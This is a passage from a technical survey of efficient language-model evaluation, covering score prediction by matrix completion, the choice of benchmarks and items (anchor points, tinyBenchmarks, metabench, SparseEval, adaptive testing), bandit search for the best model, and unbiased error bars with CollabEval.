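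Small neural networks were trained to rate each prediction by estimating the size of its error before the true score was known. Their inputs were the disagreement among several prediction methods and features like those above, such as the number of known scores. The median error was 1.83 points on the 20% of predictions rated most reliable and 3.10 points on the top 60%. Some of the reliable predictions are probably on benchmarks where all models score about the same, so the column average would also do well there.

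The same ratings give a 90% interval for each prediction. These intervals were about 27 points wide, so if the predicted score is 70, the actual score could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 83. The median error can still be below 5 points because the median doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are.

### Asking a language model instead

GPT-5.5 also predicted the hidden scores. For each one, the prompt contained the known scores of the model being predicted and the results of the five most similar models. When the prompt gave the real names of models and benchmarks, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points, clearly better than BenchPress. When labels replaced the names, its error rose to 4.70, slightly worse than BenchPress's 4.63.

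Including the names therefore improved the predictions by 1.2 points. GPT-5.5 may have memorized some of the hidden scores, which were public, or it may have used general knowledge, for instance that one benchmark is a harder version of another. The experiment can't separate the two. Only general knowledge would help predict the scores of a model released after GPT-5.5 was trained.

### Choosing benchmarks for models outside the data

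Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, tested the choice of benchmarks more strictly, by keeping the test models out of the selection. The predictor is simple. It treats a model's rescaled scores as a draw from a multivariate bell curve and computes

ẑ_U = R_UA R_AA⁻¹ z_A

where z_A holds the scores on the selected benchmarks, R_AA the correlations among those benchmarks, and R_UA their correlations with the others. With one selected benchmark, this is just multiplication. If a model is 1.5 standard deviations above average on it, and another benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with it, the prediction for the other is 1.2 standard deviations above average.

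Smola recommends selecting benchmarks with a rule called facility location. It gives each benchmark a credit equal to its highest correlation with any selected benchmark, then adds the benchmark that raises the total credit most. Criteria from information theory did worse. Entropy, for example, favors the benchmark that the selected ones predict worst, but that benchmark may not help predict any others. An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information, but that result depended on how rounding errors broke a tie.

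The table shows R², the share of the variance in the other benchmarks' scores that five selected benchmarks explained. An R² of zero means the predictions were no better than using each benchmark's average score.

| Data | Models × benchmarks | Coverage | R², facility location | R², random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.919 | 0.890 |
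| MTEB, tests of text-search models | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| MERGED, from nine leaderboards | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.614 | 0.563 |
| An early version of the BenchPress matrix | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.053 | 0.120 |

With five benchmarks, only the MMLU difference is statistically significant. On the BenchPress data, no selection rule significantly beat random choice at any number of benchmarks, apparently because too few pairs of benchmarks have enough models in common. A rule that maximizes explained variance had a predicted R² of 0.756, based on the estimated correlations, but an actual R² of −0.085.

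Zeng and Papailiopoulos give an example of how such correlations can mislead. GDPval, a test of office work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, have a correlation of 0.99 in their matrix, but only five models have scores on both, all of them strong. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation of at least 0.85 in absolute value about 7% of the time, and a search through 30 such benchmarks would usually find at least one correlation that strong. Their finding that 127 of 132 benchmarks have a partner with a correlation that strong is therefore less informative than it sounds.

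These results cast doubt on whether the five benchmarks behind the 3.93 figure are the best five to run on the next model. They don't show that BenchPress itself fails on new models, because Smola used a smaller matrix, a different predictor and a measure that penalizes large errors heavily, while a median ignores them.

A better method can improve predictions without more data. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on more than a million artificial matrices with various ranks and patterns of gaps. It treats each cell as a token, like a piece of a word in a language model, and relates it to the other cells in its row and then in its column. It can be used on a new matrix without further training, and the user doesn't have to choose a rank.

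Saha and colleagues tested MatrixFormer on Smola's four matrices, with 15 benchmarks selected by mutual information. On the early BenchPress data, its root mean squared error was 0.907 standard deviations, compared with 1.179 for Smola's predictor, which did about as well as the column averages. On MERGED, the errors were 0.608 for MatrixFormer and 0.717 for Smola's predictor. Smola's predictor was slightly better on the two denser matrices, with an error of 0.271 on MMLU compared with MatrixFormer's 0.290. MatrixFormer's advantage is thus largest where correlations are hard to estimate. Saha and colleagues did not compare it with the BenchPress method.

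### Two factors or eight

Smola also found that explaining 90% of the variance takes 2 factors for the MMLU subjects, 6 for MTEB and 8 for MERGED. *Certifiable Evaluation* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports an effective rank of 8 for 157 models on 86 tasks from six benchmark suites. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier studies, including one that found a single factor explained 85% of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks and another that found three factors in 29 models' scores on 27 HELM tasks.

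Differences in the data explain much of this disagreement. MMLU's subjects all use the same kind of multiple-choice question, which leaves little for a third factor to describe, while the two collections with eight factors combine tests from many sources. The range of models also matters. If a matrix includes both tiny models and the strongest ones, general capability dominates the differences in scores. Among models of similar strength, general capability varies less, so their particular strengths account for more of the differences.

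The effective rank of a matrix also depends on how it is defined. Suppose the factors of a matrix explain 80%, 12%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 1% of the variance. It takes two factors to explain at least 90%, three to explain at least 95% and five to explain 99%. The stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance explained by the largest factor, is 1.25.

Choosing the rank by prediction error, as was done for BenchPress, shows only how many factors the available scores can estimate well enough to be useful. Each extra factor adds estimation error. By the approximation used for the additive model, this error is about 1/n_i + 1/n_j of the remaining variance, where n_i and n_j are the numbers of known scores in the cell's row and column. With half of the BenchPress matrix hidden, those numbers average about 15 and 10, so a third factor has to explain roughly 17% of the variance left by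 the first two before it improves predictions. In the complete MMLU matrix, the threshold is about 2%. The BenchPress data could therefore contain a real third factor that would make predictions worse if included. The best rank may rise as more of the matrix is filled in.

The number of benchmarks an evaluator needs also depends on the purpose. *SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) aims only to preserve each model's average win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it wins. It looks for the smallest set of datasets whose win rates have a correlation of at least 0.95 with those on the full benchmark. The paper calls this correlation "coverage", which is different from the share of cells measured. One dataset out of 16 was enough for HELM and one out of 58 for MMLU, while BIG-bench Lite, a more varied collection, took 21 out of 74. Datasets drawn at random did nearly as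 well, needing on average 2.5 for HELM, 2.3 for MMLU and 25 for BIG-bench Lite.

An average win rate mostly reflects general capability, so a single dataset can reproduce it even when several factors underlie the scores. Subramani and colleagues also report a mean squared error near zero when predicting the remaining scores, but on a scale from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.0025 would still mean typical errors of 5 percentage points. Their test sets were small, with 6 models for HELM, 16 for MMLU and 9 for BIG-bench Lite.

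Karuturi and colleagues have the most demanding goal: an interval guaranteed to contain a model's score on an untested task with a chosen probability. They prove that no useful guarantee is possible when a model has been tested on fewer tasks than there are factors, because different sets of abilities could have produced the same scores. BenchPress can still predict well on average from so few scores because most models resemble earlier ones, but a guarantee must also cover models that don't.

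Their intervals become wide when the selected tasks all depend on the same mix of abilities, so they choose tasks that differ from one another, using a criterion called D-optimality. This halved the width of the intervals compared with random selection, and the share of true scores inside the 95% intervals was within 0.8 percentage points of 95%. According to Smola, D-optimality is the same as the entropy criterion, which did worse than facility location at predicting scores. The two results are compatible, because a task unlike all the others does little to improve the average prediction but can reveal a weakness that the others would not.

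## Choosing which items to run on a new model

An evaluator can choose items within a benchmark much as Smola chose whole benchmarks, but from thousands of candidates instead of a few dozen. Earlier models have answered every item, and the new model will answer perhaps a hundred. The evaluator has to pick those hundred and then estimate the full score from the answers. Most papers propose a method for both steps together, so it is easy to mistake gains from better prediction for gains from better item selection.

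### Grouping items that models answer alike

If the same models do well on two items, running both is mostly a waste. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, turned this observation into a method:

1. Record the probability that each historical model gave to the correct answer on each item, and convert it to a logit.
2. For every pair of items, compute the correlation between their logits across the historical models.
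3. Choose the anchor items so that every other item correlates as strongly as possible with its nearest anchor. This is K-medoids clustering, in which the center of each cluster must be a real item.
4. Run the new model on the anchors and average its results, weighting each anchor by its cluster's share of the benchmark.

Suppose ten items form clusters of five, three and two, and a new model gets their anchors right, wrong and right, respectively. Its estimated score is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2, or 70%. If it had also got the first anchor wrong, the estimate would have been 20%. Unequal weights make the estimate depend heavily on a few answers.

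Vivek and colleagues averaged the probabilities of correct answers instead of right-or-wrong scores, and used the averages only to rank models. Their data covered 87 combinations of a language model and a prompt on six language-understanding tasks. They used ten combinations as the historical models and ranked the other 77 using 1 to 30 items. Kendall's tau averaged 0.61 for anchor items and 0.53 for random ones. On one task, they correctly identified the better of two models 84% of the time with three anchor items, compared with 67% with three random items.

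The advantage faded as the number of items grew. In 19 of 30 test settings, random items did just as well before the sample reached 100, and in five of those they went on to do better. Vivek and colleagues point out that average probability doesn't rank models exactly as accuracy does, even when every item has been run, so adding items can't remove all of their method's error, as it can with random sampling.

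### Grouping items by their parameters

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to right and wrong answers, which made it usable on more kinds of benchmark. They also fitted an item response model with up to 15 abilities per AI model and clustered items by their fitted parameters, which capture how hard each item is and which abilities it requires. This worked better than clustering by raw answers when the new models were unusual. On 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology or finance, the error grew markedly for anchors chosen from raw answers but only slightly for anchors chosen from item parameters.

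The new model's answers on the anchors can be used to estimate its full score in two ways. The first is the weighted average described above. The second is the usual item response prediction, which combines the observed answers with modeled probabilities for the remaining items. With 100 anchors from the roughly 14,000 items in MMLU, the observed answers get only 0.7% of the weight in the second estimate, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on the item response model.

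The weighted average has little bias but a lot of random error, while the modeled estimate has little random error but may be biased. The method mixes them:

final estimate = λ × weighted average + (1 − λ) × modeled estimate

λ = b² / (b² + v)

where v is the variance of the weighted average and b is the typical bias of the modeled estimate, measured on historical models left out of the fit. This λ minimizes the expected squared error, λ²v + (1 − λ)²b². If the weighted average has a standard error of 2.2 points and the modeled estimate a bias of 3 points, λ is about 0.65. If the bias is only 1 point, λ falls to 0.17.

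Maia Polo and colleagues estimated MMLU scores with an average error of about 2 points, using 100 anchor items and results from about 300 earlier models. For a model with 60% accuracy, a random sample of 100 items would give an average error of about 3.9 points.

### Fisher information

Clustering selects items that represent the rest. Another approach selects items whose answers reveal the most about a model's ability. Items that the new model will almost certainly pass or almost certainly fail reveal very little.

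Fisher information makes this precise. In the two-parameter model, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to ability is a(y − p), where a is the item's discrimination, y is 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, and p is the chance of a right answer. The more this slope varies with the answer, the more the answer shifts the ability estimate. Fisher information is the variance of the slope:

I(θ) = a² p(1 − p)

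For a given a, this is largest when p is 0.5, which happens when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. The table shows the consequences for items with a discrimination of 1:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
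|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |

High discrimination helps most when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability. Doubling discrimination from 1 to 2 quadruples the information from an item whose difficulty exactly matches the model's ability, from 0.25 to 1. But if the item is two units too easy, the same change reduces the information from 0.105 to 0.071, because the model is almost certain to answer correctly.

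### A fixed set of informative items

A set of items meant for every future model has to be informative at all levels of ability. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, built such a set from six benchmarks with 28,632 items in total, using the results of more than 5,000 models:

1. Remove items that nearly every model passes and items whose results are unrelated to the total score.
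2. Draw 10,000 random subsets of each benchmark and keep one, with 350 items, that predicts the full score well on models not used to fit the prediction.
3. Fit an item response model with one ability to these items.
4. Divide the range of abilities into bins with equal numbers of models, and keep the most informative item for each bin.
5. Predict full scores from the remaining items with a regression that can follow a curve.

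This left 858 items, or 3% of the total. The root mean squared error was 1.24 points on average for a single benchmark and 0.58 points for the average of all six. The chosen items did better than the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size, though part of the gain may come from the regression, which also uses a model's estimated abilities on the other benchmarks.

An intermediate result suggests that improving the prediction step can reduce error. With 350 items per benchmark, still chosen by random search, the lowest error on ARC was 1.18 points for a regression on the plain subset score. Adding the estimated ability, which also reflects which items the model got right, reduced the error to 0.89 points.

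A developer who repeatedly tests on the same fixed set of 858 items may end up tuning a model to them. Kipnis and colleagues therefore released a second set with no items in common with the first.

### Tests that adapt to the model

Instead of covering every ability, an adaptive test finds the informative items for one model as it goes along. Standardized exams taken on a computer often work this way. The usual procedure is:

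1. Start with an average ability as the estimate.
2. Compute the Fisher information of each remaining item at the current estimate.
3. Run the item with the most information.
4. Update the ability estimate and repeat until its standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this idea to models still in training. Halfway through a simulated training run, when the model's estimated ability was 0, the most informative HellaSwag items were those with difficulties near 0. As the model improves, harder items become the most informative.

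In the ARC experiment by Li, Tang and colleagues, described earlier, choosing items adaptively more than halved the error in the ability estimates but didn't improve the prediction of accuracy. An adaptive test picks items that the model has about an even chance of passing, so a weak model and a strong one may both get half of them right. The share of right answers is then almost useless for predicting the full score, and the evaluator has to rely on the fitted item parameters to convert ability into accuracy.

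Adaptive testing is also slower, since the evaluator needs each answer before choosing the next item. Maia Polo and colleagues got lower errors on MMLU with an adaptive version of their method, but it took more than five minutes to run. On an agent benchmark where each task can take three hours, running 30 tasks one after another could take almost four days, while a fixed set of 30 can run all at once. Choosing items in batches would be a compromise between adapting to the model's answers and finishing quickly.

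### Learning the anchors and the prediction

Both clustering and Fisher information choose items without checking how well those items predict the full score. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SparseEval*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, choose them for that purpose directly. A small neural network takes a model's answers on the anchors and predicts its full score. The anchors then change in response to the network's mistakes:

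1. Start with anchors from clustering or a random draw, whichever does better on a validation set of models.
2. Train the network on the historical models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its weights in the direction that reduces the error.
3. Compute the network's error for each historical model, positive where it overestimates the full score and negative where it underestimates it.
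4. For each item outside the set, code a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, multiply each model's answer by that model's error, add up the products and ignore the sign of the result. A large total means that the item separates overestimated models from underestimated ones.
5. For each current anchor, compute how strongly the loss responds to small changes in its answers. A weak response means that the network barely uses it.
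6. Replace the weakest anchor with the strongest candidate. After ten such replacements, train a final network.

With nearly 5,000 historical models and 100 anchors, the average error was 0.84 points on MMLU and at most 1.62 points on the five other benchmarks. Kendall's tau was between 0.90 and 0.94. Results were worse on models from an unfamiliar family. When the DeepSeek models were left out of training, the error on 13 of them averaged 2.1 points and reached 4.6 on one.

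The same experiments also tested the 2023 and 2024 methods. The tinyBenchmarks method still estimated scores well, with errors of 1.8 to 2.4 points from 100 items. It ranked models less well, putting about one pair in seven in the wrong order on WinoGrande. Anchor Points was erratic. On ARC, its error rose from 2.3 points with 80 anchors to 10.6 with 100. Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that weighting anchors by cluster size isn't enough.

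Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with only 15 or 30 historical models. They kept the items chosen by the older methods but replaced the prediction step with kernel ridge regression, a penalized regression that can also use combinations of answers, such as whether a model got both items in a pair right. This improved both Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks. They left neural networks out of their main method, and they found that metabench performed poorly in this setting because its item response model needs many more historical models to fit well.

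For choosing items, Bowyer and colleagues use a rule called minimum redundancy maximum relevance. It adds the item with the highest value of

(information shared with the full score) / (average information shared with the items already chosen)

Information here means mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An item that duplicates an earlier choice has a large denominator, so the rule does not select it. The rule does poorly with very few historical models, presumably because their results are too few to show reliably which items are related.

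All these methods require other models' answers to the same items. *Scales++* (2025) calls them "model-centric" and instead describes each item by its cognitive demands, which would help with a new benchmark that few models have been run on.

### What each method needed

| Method | Benchmark | Historical models | Items run | Share of items | Error, points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
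| Anchor Points | Six language tasks | 10 | 1–30 | 11% or less | No score estimate | Kendall 0.61 |
| tinyBenchmarks | MMLU | About 300 | 100 | 0.7% | About 2 | Kendall 0.83 in the later test |
| metabench | Six benchmarks | Over 5,000 | 858 | 3.0% | 1.24 | Spearman 0.94 |
| Adaptive test | ARC | Over 3,000 | About 89 | 11% | 3.2 | Not compared here |
| SparseEval | MMLU | Nearly 5,000 | 100 | 0.7% | 0.84 | Kendall 0.91 |

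Only the tinyBenchmarks and SparseEval rows cover the same benchmark with the same number of items, but the original tinyBenchmarks error was obtained with far fewer historical models. With thousands of them, its error was 2.2 points. The metabench error is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses. It would be about 25% higher than the average absolute error if the errors followed a bell curve. The metabench Spearman correlation compares the full score with a single general ability, not with the predicted score. Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's rho for the same pair of rankings.

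The share of items run on a new model is a poor measure of the saving unless the evaluations behind the historical results are also counted. A small team can produce ten complete rows of results, but five thousand exist only for benchmarks with a large public leaderboard, and those tend to be older question sets.

### Do chosen items beat random ones?

A fair test has to hold the prediction method fixed. Zhang, Guo and colleagues did this by training the same kind of network on random anchors. The averages over their six benchmarks are:

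| Items | Prediction | Error, 20 items | Error, 100 items | Kendall's tau, 20 items | Kendall's tau, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tinyBenchmarks anchors | tinyBenchmarks formula | 5.20 | 2.07 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Random | Neural network | 2.85 | 1.25 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| SparseEval anchors | Neural network | 2.02 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

A good predictor with random items beats a weaker one with chosen items. At 100 items, the network accounts for about five sixths of the improvement over tinyBenchmarks, and the choice of items accounts for the rest. On MMLU, the chosen anchors reduced the error by less than 0.01 points. Choosing well matters more with 20 items, because a random draw of that size can easily miss a whole group of similar questions, while a draw of 100 usually includes at least one from every large group.

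The network learned from thousands of models, so these proportions may not apply when there are only a few. With about 30 historical models, Bowyer and colleagues still found that well-chosen items and kernel ridge regression beat the random-sample baselines from Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's comparison of eleven methods. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) found that several selection rules, including one based on item response theory, also beat random choice for selecting texts to give to human evaluators.

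Fisher information did badly as a criterion for selecting items in a July 2026 test. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) used the answers of 12 models to 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. The underlying item response model, PSN-IRT, uses neural networks to estimate each model's ability and each item's parameters. When Fisher information was computed from those estimates, 88% of the items had almost none at the ability of the strongest model. A second criterion, which averaged the information over a range of plausible difficulties for each item, reduced that share to 6.5%.

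Mandujano Reyes then ranked the models using only the items with the most information, and compared the result with the ability ranking from all the items. These are the values of Kendall's tau when the models were ranked by their accuracy on the subset:

| Items in the subset | Information from the estimates | Information averaged over difficulty | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78–0.79 |
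| 100 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.83 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.86–0.88 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.86–0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89–0.90 |

The random column gives results from two separate sets of 20 draws. Averaging over difficulty helped at every subset size from 100 upwards, but neither criterion reliably beat random choice. When a second set of results is included, in which models were ranked by an ability estimated from the subset, random items did better in 19 of 20 comparisons, and the difference in the remaining one was 0.001.

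Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the reference ranking, which came from the same fitted model and item parameters that scored the subsets. Almost any reasonable sample can reproduce such a ranking, so careful selection can show little advantage in this test. An outside reference, such as the human preference ranking used in the original PSN-IRT work, might give a different result. The reference ranking was also uncertain, since the fitted model could confidently separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of AI models.

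That caveat explains why random items did so well, but not why the chosen ones did so much worse. At 200 items, choosing by estimated information put about 15 of the 66 pairs in the wrong order, compared with about four for random items. This is probably because each item's parameters were estimated from at most 12 answers, so picking the items with the highest estimated information favors those whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. Items that are informative at one ability also provide little information about models far above or below it, and the estimated abilities ranged from −7.4 to 6.8. The result is at most weak evidence against the metabench procedure, which estimates parameters from thousands of models and picks items for every level of ability.

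### Finding the best of many models

Sometimes the evaluator only wants to find the best of many candidates, not score a new model. The candidates may be different models, or one model with different prompts or settings. In this case, it is a waste of money to score the weak candidates precisely.

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their simpler algorithm, UCB-E, gives each candidate an optimistic score:

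optimistic score = average so far + √(a / number of items run)

They set a to 1. At each step, the algorithm picks the candidate with the highest optimistic score and runs it on a random item it hasn't yet answered. If one candidate has averaged 0.70 over 25 items and another 0.75 over 100, their optimistic scores are 0.90 and 0.85, so the first gets the next item even though its average is lower. A candidate 30 points behind the best typically drops out after about 11 items, while one 5 points behind may need 400.

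The second algorithm, UCB-E-LRF, adds matrix completion:

1. Run a random 5% of the cells.
2. Fit 64 rank-1 factorizations, each with some of the measured cells randomly left out.
3. Fill each empty cell with the average of the 64 predictions, and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty.
4. Give each candidate an optimistic score, equal to its average over measured and predicted cells plus an allowance for uncertainty.
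5. Run the candidate with the highest score on the items where its predictions are least certain, refit and repeat.

Zhou and colleagues tested both algorithms on six complete matrices with 103 to 205 candidates and 784 to 1,546 items. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, they removed GPT-4 Turbo, the obvious winner, leaving 153 models. Both algorithms found the best of these in all 50 trials after running 8% of the cells, while methods that spread their evaluations evenly needed 80% to 90%. In some tests, a choice counted as correct if it scored within 0.1 or 1 point of the true best; in others, it counted if the difference was not statistically significant.

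The saving depends on how close the candidates' scores are. Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty by adding up 1/gap² over all the losing candidates, where gap is the distance from the best score on a 0-to-1 scale. A candidate 10 points behind adds 100 to the total, and one 1 point behind adds 10,000. The easiest matrix required measuring less than 5% of the cells, and the hardest, which compared prompts for a single model, required more than 20%. Matrix completion reduced the budget needed by about 10 percentage points on the hard matrices but increased it by 2 to 3 points on the easy ones. A matrix rank of 1 worked better than 2 or 5, as expected with so few measured cells.

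Under the theorem on UCB-E, the chance of success approaches 100% as the budget grows. But for the 153 models on AlpacaEval, the theorem's lower bound on that chance is below zero even if every cell is run, so the bound isn't useful at this scale.

The 8% is a share of the whole matrix, with no historical models, so it isn't comparable to the 0.7% of one row that SparseEval needs. The algorithms also fill the matrix very unevenly. A good candidate that happens to fail its early items may be run on few others, leaving its recorded average too low. The results can support a choice of winner, but an evaluator who also wants a full ranking has to run more items on the candidates that were tested least.

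## Error bars and rankings from partial evaluations

An evaluator who has run each model on part of a benchmark needs to know how far off the scores may be and whether a different sample of items would have ranked the models differently.

### The chance that two models swap places

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 78%, and each answers its own random sample of 100 items. Each estimate has a standard error of about 4 points. The variances of independent errors add up, so the standard error of the difference is

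√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) = 0.058

The true gap of 2 points is about a third of this. If the errors follow a bell curve, the weaker model comes out ahead about 36% of the time, counting each tie as half an error.

Giving both models the same 100 items helps, because an unusually hard sample then lowers both scores. The variance of the difference becomes

(v₁ + v₂ − 2ρ√(v₁v₂)) / n

where v is p(1 − p) for each model and ρ is the correlation between the two models' answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 4.1 points and the chance of the wrong order to 31%. The table gives this chance for other gaps and sample sizes, again with a correlation of 0.5 for shared items:

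| True accuracies | 100 separate items | 100 shared items | 1,000 separate items | 1,000 shared items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 79% | 43% | 40% | 29% | 22% |
| 80% and 78% | 36% | 31% | 14% | 6% |
| 80% and 75% | 20% | 12% | 0.4% | below 0.1% |
| 80% and 70% | 5% | 1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

As the sample shrinks, models with close scores are the first to be ranked in the wrong order. The number of items needed for a given reliability grows with 1/gap², so halving the gap between two models' scores roughly quadruples it. To order the 80% and 78% models correctly 95% of the time, an evaluator needs about 2,240 items per model if the models answer different items, or 1,120 if they answer the same ones. Predicted scores have the same problem. BenchPress, for example, does not reliably order models less than five points apart.

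A high rank correlation can hide these mistakes even when they affect the top of the table. If a ranking of 30 models is correct except that the best one has dropped to fifth, Spearman's rho is still 0.996 and Kendall's tau is 0.98, because 431 of the 435 pairs are in the right order. A developer who deployed the top-ranked model would get the second-best one.

Identifying the best model is also harder than ordering any single pair, because the best model has to outscore all its rivals at once. Suppose the best model has an accuracy of 80%, four rivals have 78%, and each model answers its own set of 100 items. The best model outscores any one rival about 64% of the time, but it finishes first only about a third of the time.

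### Why filling the gaps and averaging is biased

Predictions based on other models' results can reduce the error in an estimated score, but they also introduce errors. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, fills in the other 900 by matrix completion and averages all 1,000. If the predictions are 4 points too high on average, the estimated score is 3.6 points too high. The error bars don't reflect this bias, and they can be narrow because the predictions may vary little from one sample to the next.

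Fisch and colleagues tested this approach on five benchmarks. It sometimes had a larger mean squared error than the plain average of the measured scores, and its intervals contained the true score too rarely. Their own method, CollabEval, starts from the same kind of predictions but uses them as a control variate, a correlated quantity with a known average that reduces the variance of an estimate without biasing it:

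estimated score = average measured score − λ × (average prediction on the measured items − average prediction on all items)

Suppose the new model gets 74 of its 100 items right. The predictions average 71% on those items and 66% on all 1,000, which suggests the sample was 5 points easier than the full benchmark. With λ = 1, the estimate is 74 − 5, or 69%. Using predictions for the 900 unmeasured items and averaging would have given 66.3%, because the predictions were 3 points too low on the measured items and that method doesn't correct for the same shortfall on the other 900.

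The correction depends only on the difference between two averages of the same predictions, so if all the predictions are 10 points too high, the excess cancels. In a random sample, the expected difference is zero, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are, apart from a small bias from estimating λ that disappears in large samples.

The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. The best value is

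λ = covariance of true and predicted scores / variance of predicted scores

If the predictions are unrelated to the true scores, λ is close to zero, so the estimate is close to the plain average.

This kind of correction comes from prediction-powered inference, which researchers have used to combine a few human ratings with many ratings by an AI judge. That saves on human ratings, but the new model still has to answer every item. In CollabEval the predictions come from other models' scores, so an item that the evaluator skips costs almost nothing. (The weighting estimator in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's comparison corrects its predictions in a similar way.)

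### Cross-fitting

The correction works only if the predictions are as accurate on the measured items as on the others. An algorithm that was given a score can reproduce it, including its noise. Its errors would then be smaller on the measured items than on the others, and the evaluator would underestimate the bias.

One solution is to fit the predictions on half of the measured items and estimate the correction on the other half, but this wastes data when there are only a hundred. Cross-fitting uses every measured item for both purposes:

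1. Divide the items that the new models have answered into ten groups.
2. Hide all the new models' scores on the first group, keep the historical models' scores and complete the matrix. Do the same for each of the other groups.
3. For a measured cell, use the prediction from the run in which its score was hidden. For an unmeasured cell, average the ten predictions.
4. Compute λ, the estimated score and its interval.

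For step 2, Fisch and colleagues use a version of Hard-Impute that starts from each model's average measured score and raises the matrix rank from 1 to 16 as it runs.

### How much narrower the intervals become

For n measured items out of N, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

(v / n) × [1 − (1 − n/N) ρ²]

where v is the variance of the model's scores across items and ρ is now the correlation between predicted and true scores. The plain average has a variance of v/n. When the full set is much larger than the sample, a correlation of 0.7 therefore cuts the variance by 0.7², or 49%. The width of the interval depends on the square root of the variance, so it shrinks by about 29%. The table shows how much narrower the interval is than the plain average's:

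| Correlation | Tiny share of items run | 10% run | 50% run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 12% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 48% | 23% |

The gains shrink as the evaluator runs more items because the interval is for the average score on all items of this kind, and the benchmark is only a sample of them. With half the items run, even perfect predictions would narrow the interval by only 29%. An evaluator who only wants the score on the benchmark's N items can apply a finite-population correction to both methods. A correlation of 0.7 then narrows the interval by 29%, whatever fraction of the items is run.

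CollabEval assumes that the evaluator's choice of items doesn't depend on their content. A random draw satisfies this assumption, but anchor items and adaptive tests violate it because the evaluator picks items for their properties. The expected difference between the two averages is then no longer zero. CollabEval also assumes that the benchmark's items are independent draws from the population of interest, so its intervals would be too narrow if several questions were about the same passage.

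### Results on five benchmarks

Fisch and colleagues tested CollabEval on MMLU, AlpacaEval, SWE-bench, a translation benchmark with 55 target languages, and a test of whether answers are correct and supported by evidence. The number of historical systems ranged from about a dozen to 204. For each benchmark, they drew 10,000 resamples of the items and checked how often the 90% intervals contained the score on the full set. The intervals did so close to 90% of the time, even with less than a fifth of the items run.

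With 10% to 20% of the items, CollabEval's intervals for a single model were on average more than 20% narrower than those from random sampling alone, and more than 30% narrower on the evidence test. With half the items, they were 12.5% narrower on average, ranging from about 10% on SWE-bench to 17% on the evidence test. The difference disappeared as the share of items approached 100%. CollabEval needed about 45% of the items to match the precision of the plain average with 60%.

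Under the variance formula, both the 12.5% reduction and the drop from 60% to 45% imply a correlation of just under 0.7 between predicted and true scores. A saving of this size is useful but much smaller than SparseEval's, which cut 14,000 items to 100. SparseEval, however, used data from nearly 5,000 historical models and does not guarantee unbiased estimates.

The choice of completion algorithm affected the width of the intervals, but not their validity. With half the items run, the average reduction was 13.5% for a small neural network and 10.2% for nuclear-norm minimization. A two-parameter item response model, which applies only to right-or-wrong scores, gave reductions of 1.7% on MMLU and 5.9% on SWE-bench. Raising the maximum matrix rank from 1 to 16 increased the average reduction from 7.6% to 12.5%. BenchPress did best with two factors, but the complete historical rows here could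 support more.

Historical models chosen at random worked slightly better than the highest-scoring ones and better than the lowest-scoring ones. Even the lowest-scoring group narrowed the intervals somewhat.

### Intervals for the difference between two models

To compare models i and j, CollabEval subtracts one corrected estimate from the other. The simplest case is when both have run the same n items. Let D be the difference between their scores on an item. The variance of the estimated gap is then

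(variance of D / n) × [1 − (1 − n/N) R²]

where R² is the share of the variance in D that the two models' predictions explain together. The best values of λ for the gap generally differ from those for the two separate scores, so the method computes them again.

In the example of the 80% and 78% models with 100 shared items, an R² of 0.49 would reduce the chance of ranking the models in the wrong order from 31% to about 25%, if the benchmark were much larger than the sample. The evaluator still couldn't be confident which model is better.

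Fisch and colleagues report intervals more than 30% narrower for differences between two new models. Their baseline gives each model its own random items, so part of the gain comes from testing both models on the same items. If the correlation between the two models' answers is 0.5, sharing items narrows the interval by about 29% without any predictions. CollabEval with shared items did better than sharing alone, so an evaluator comparing new models should use CollabEval and share items. A historical model has already run all the items, so a new model compared with it will always share its items.

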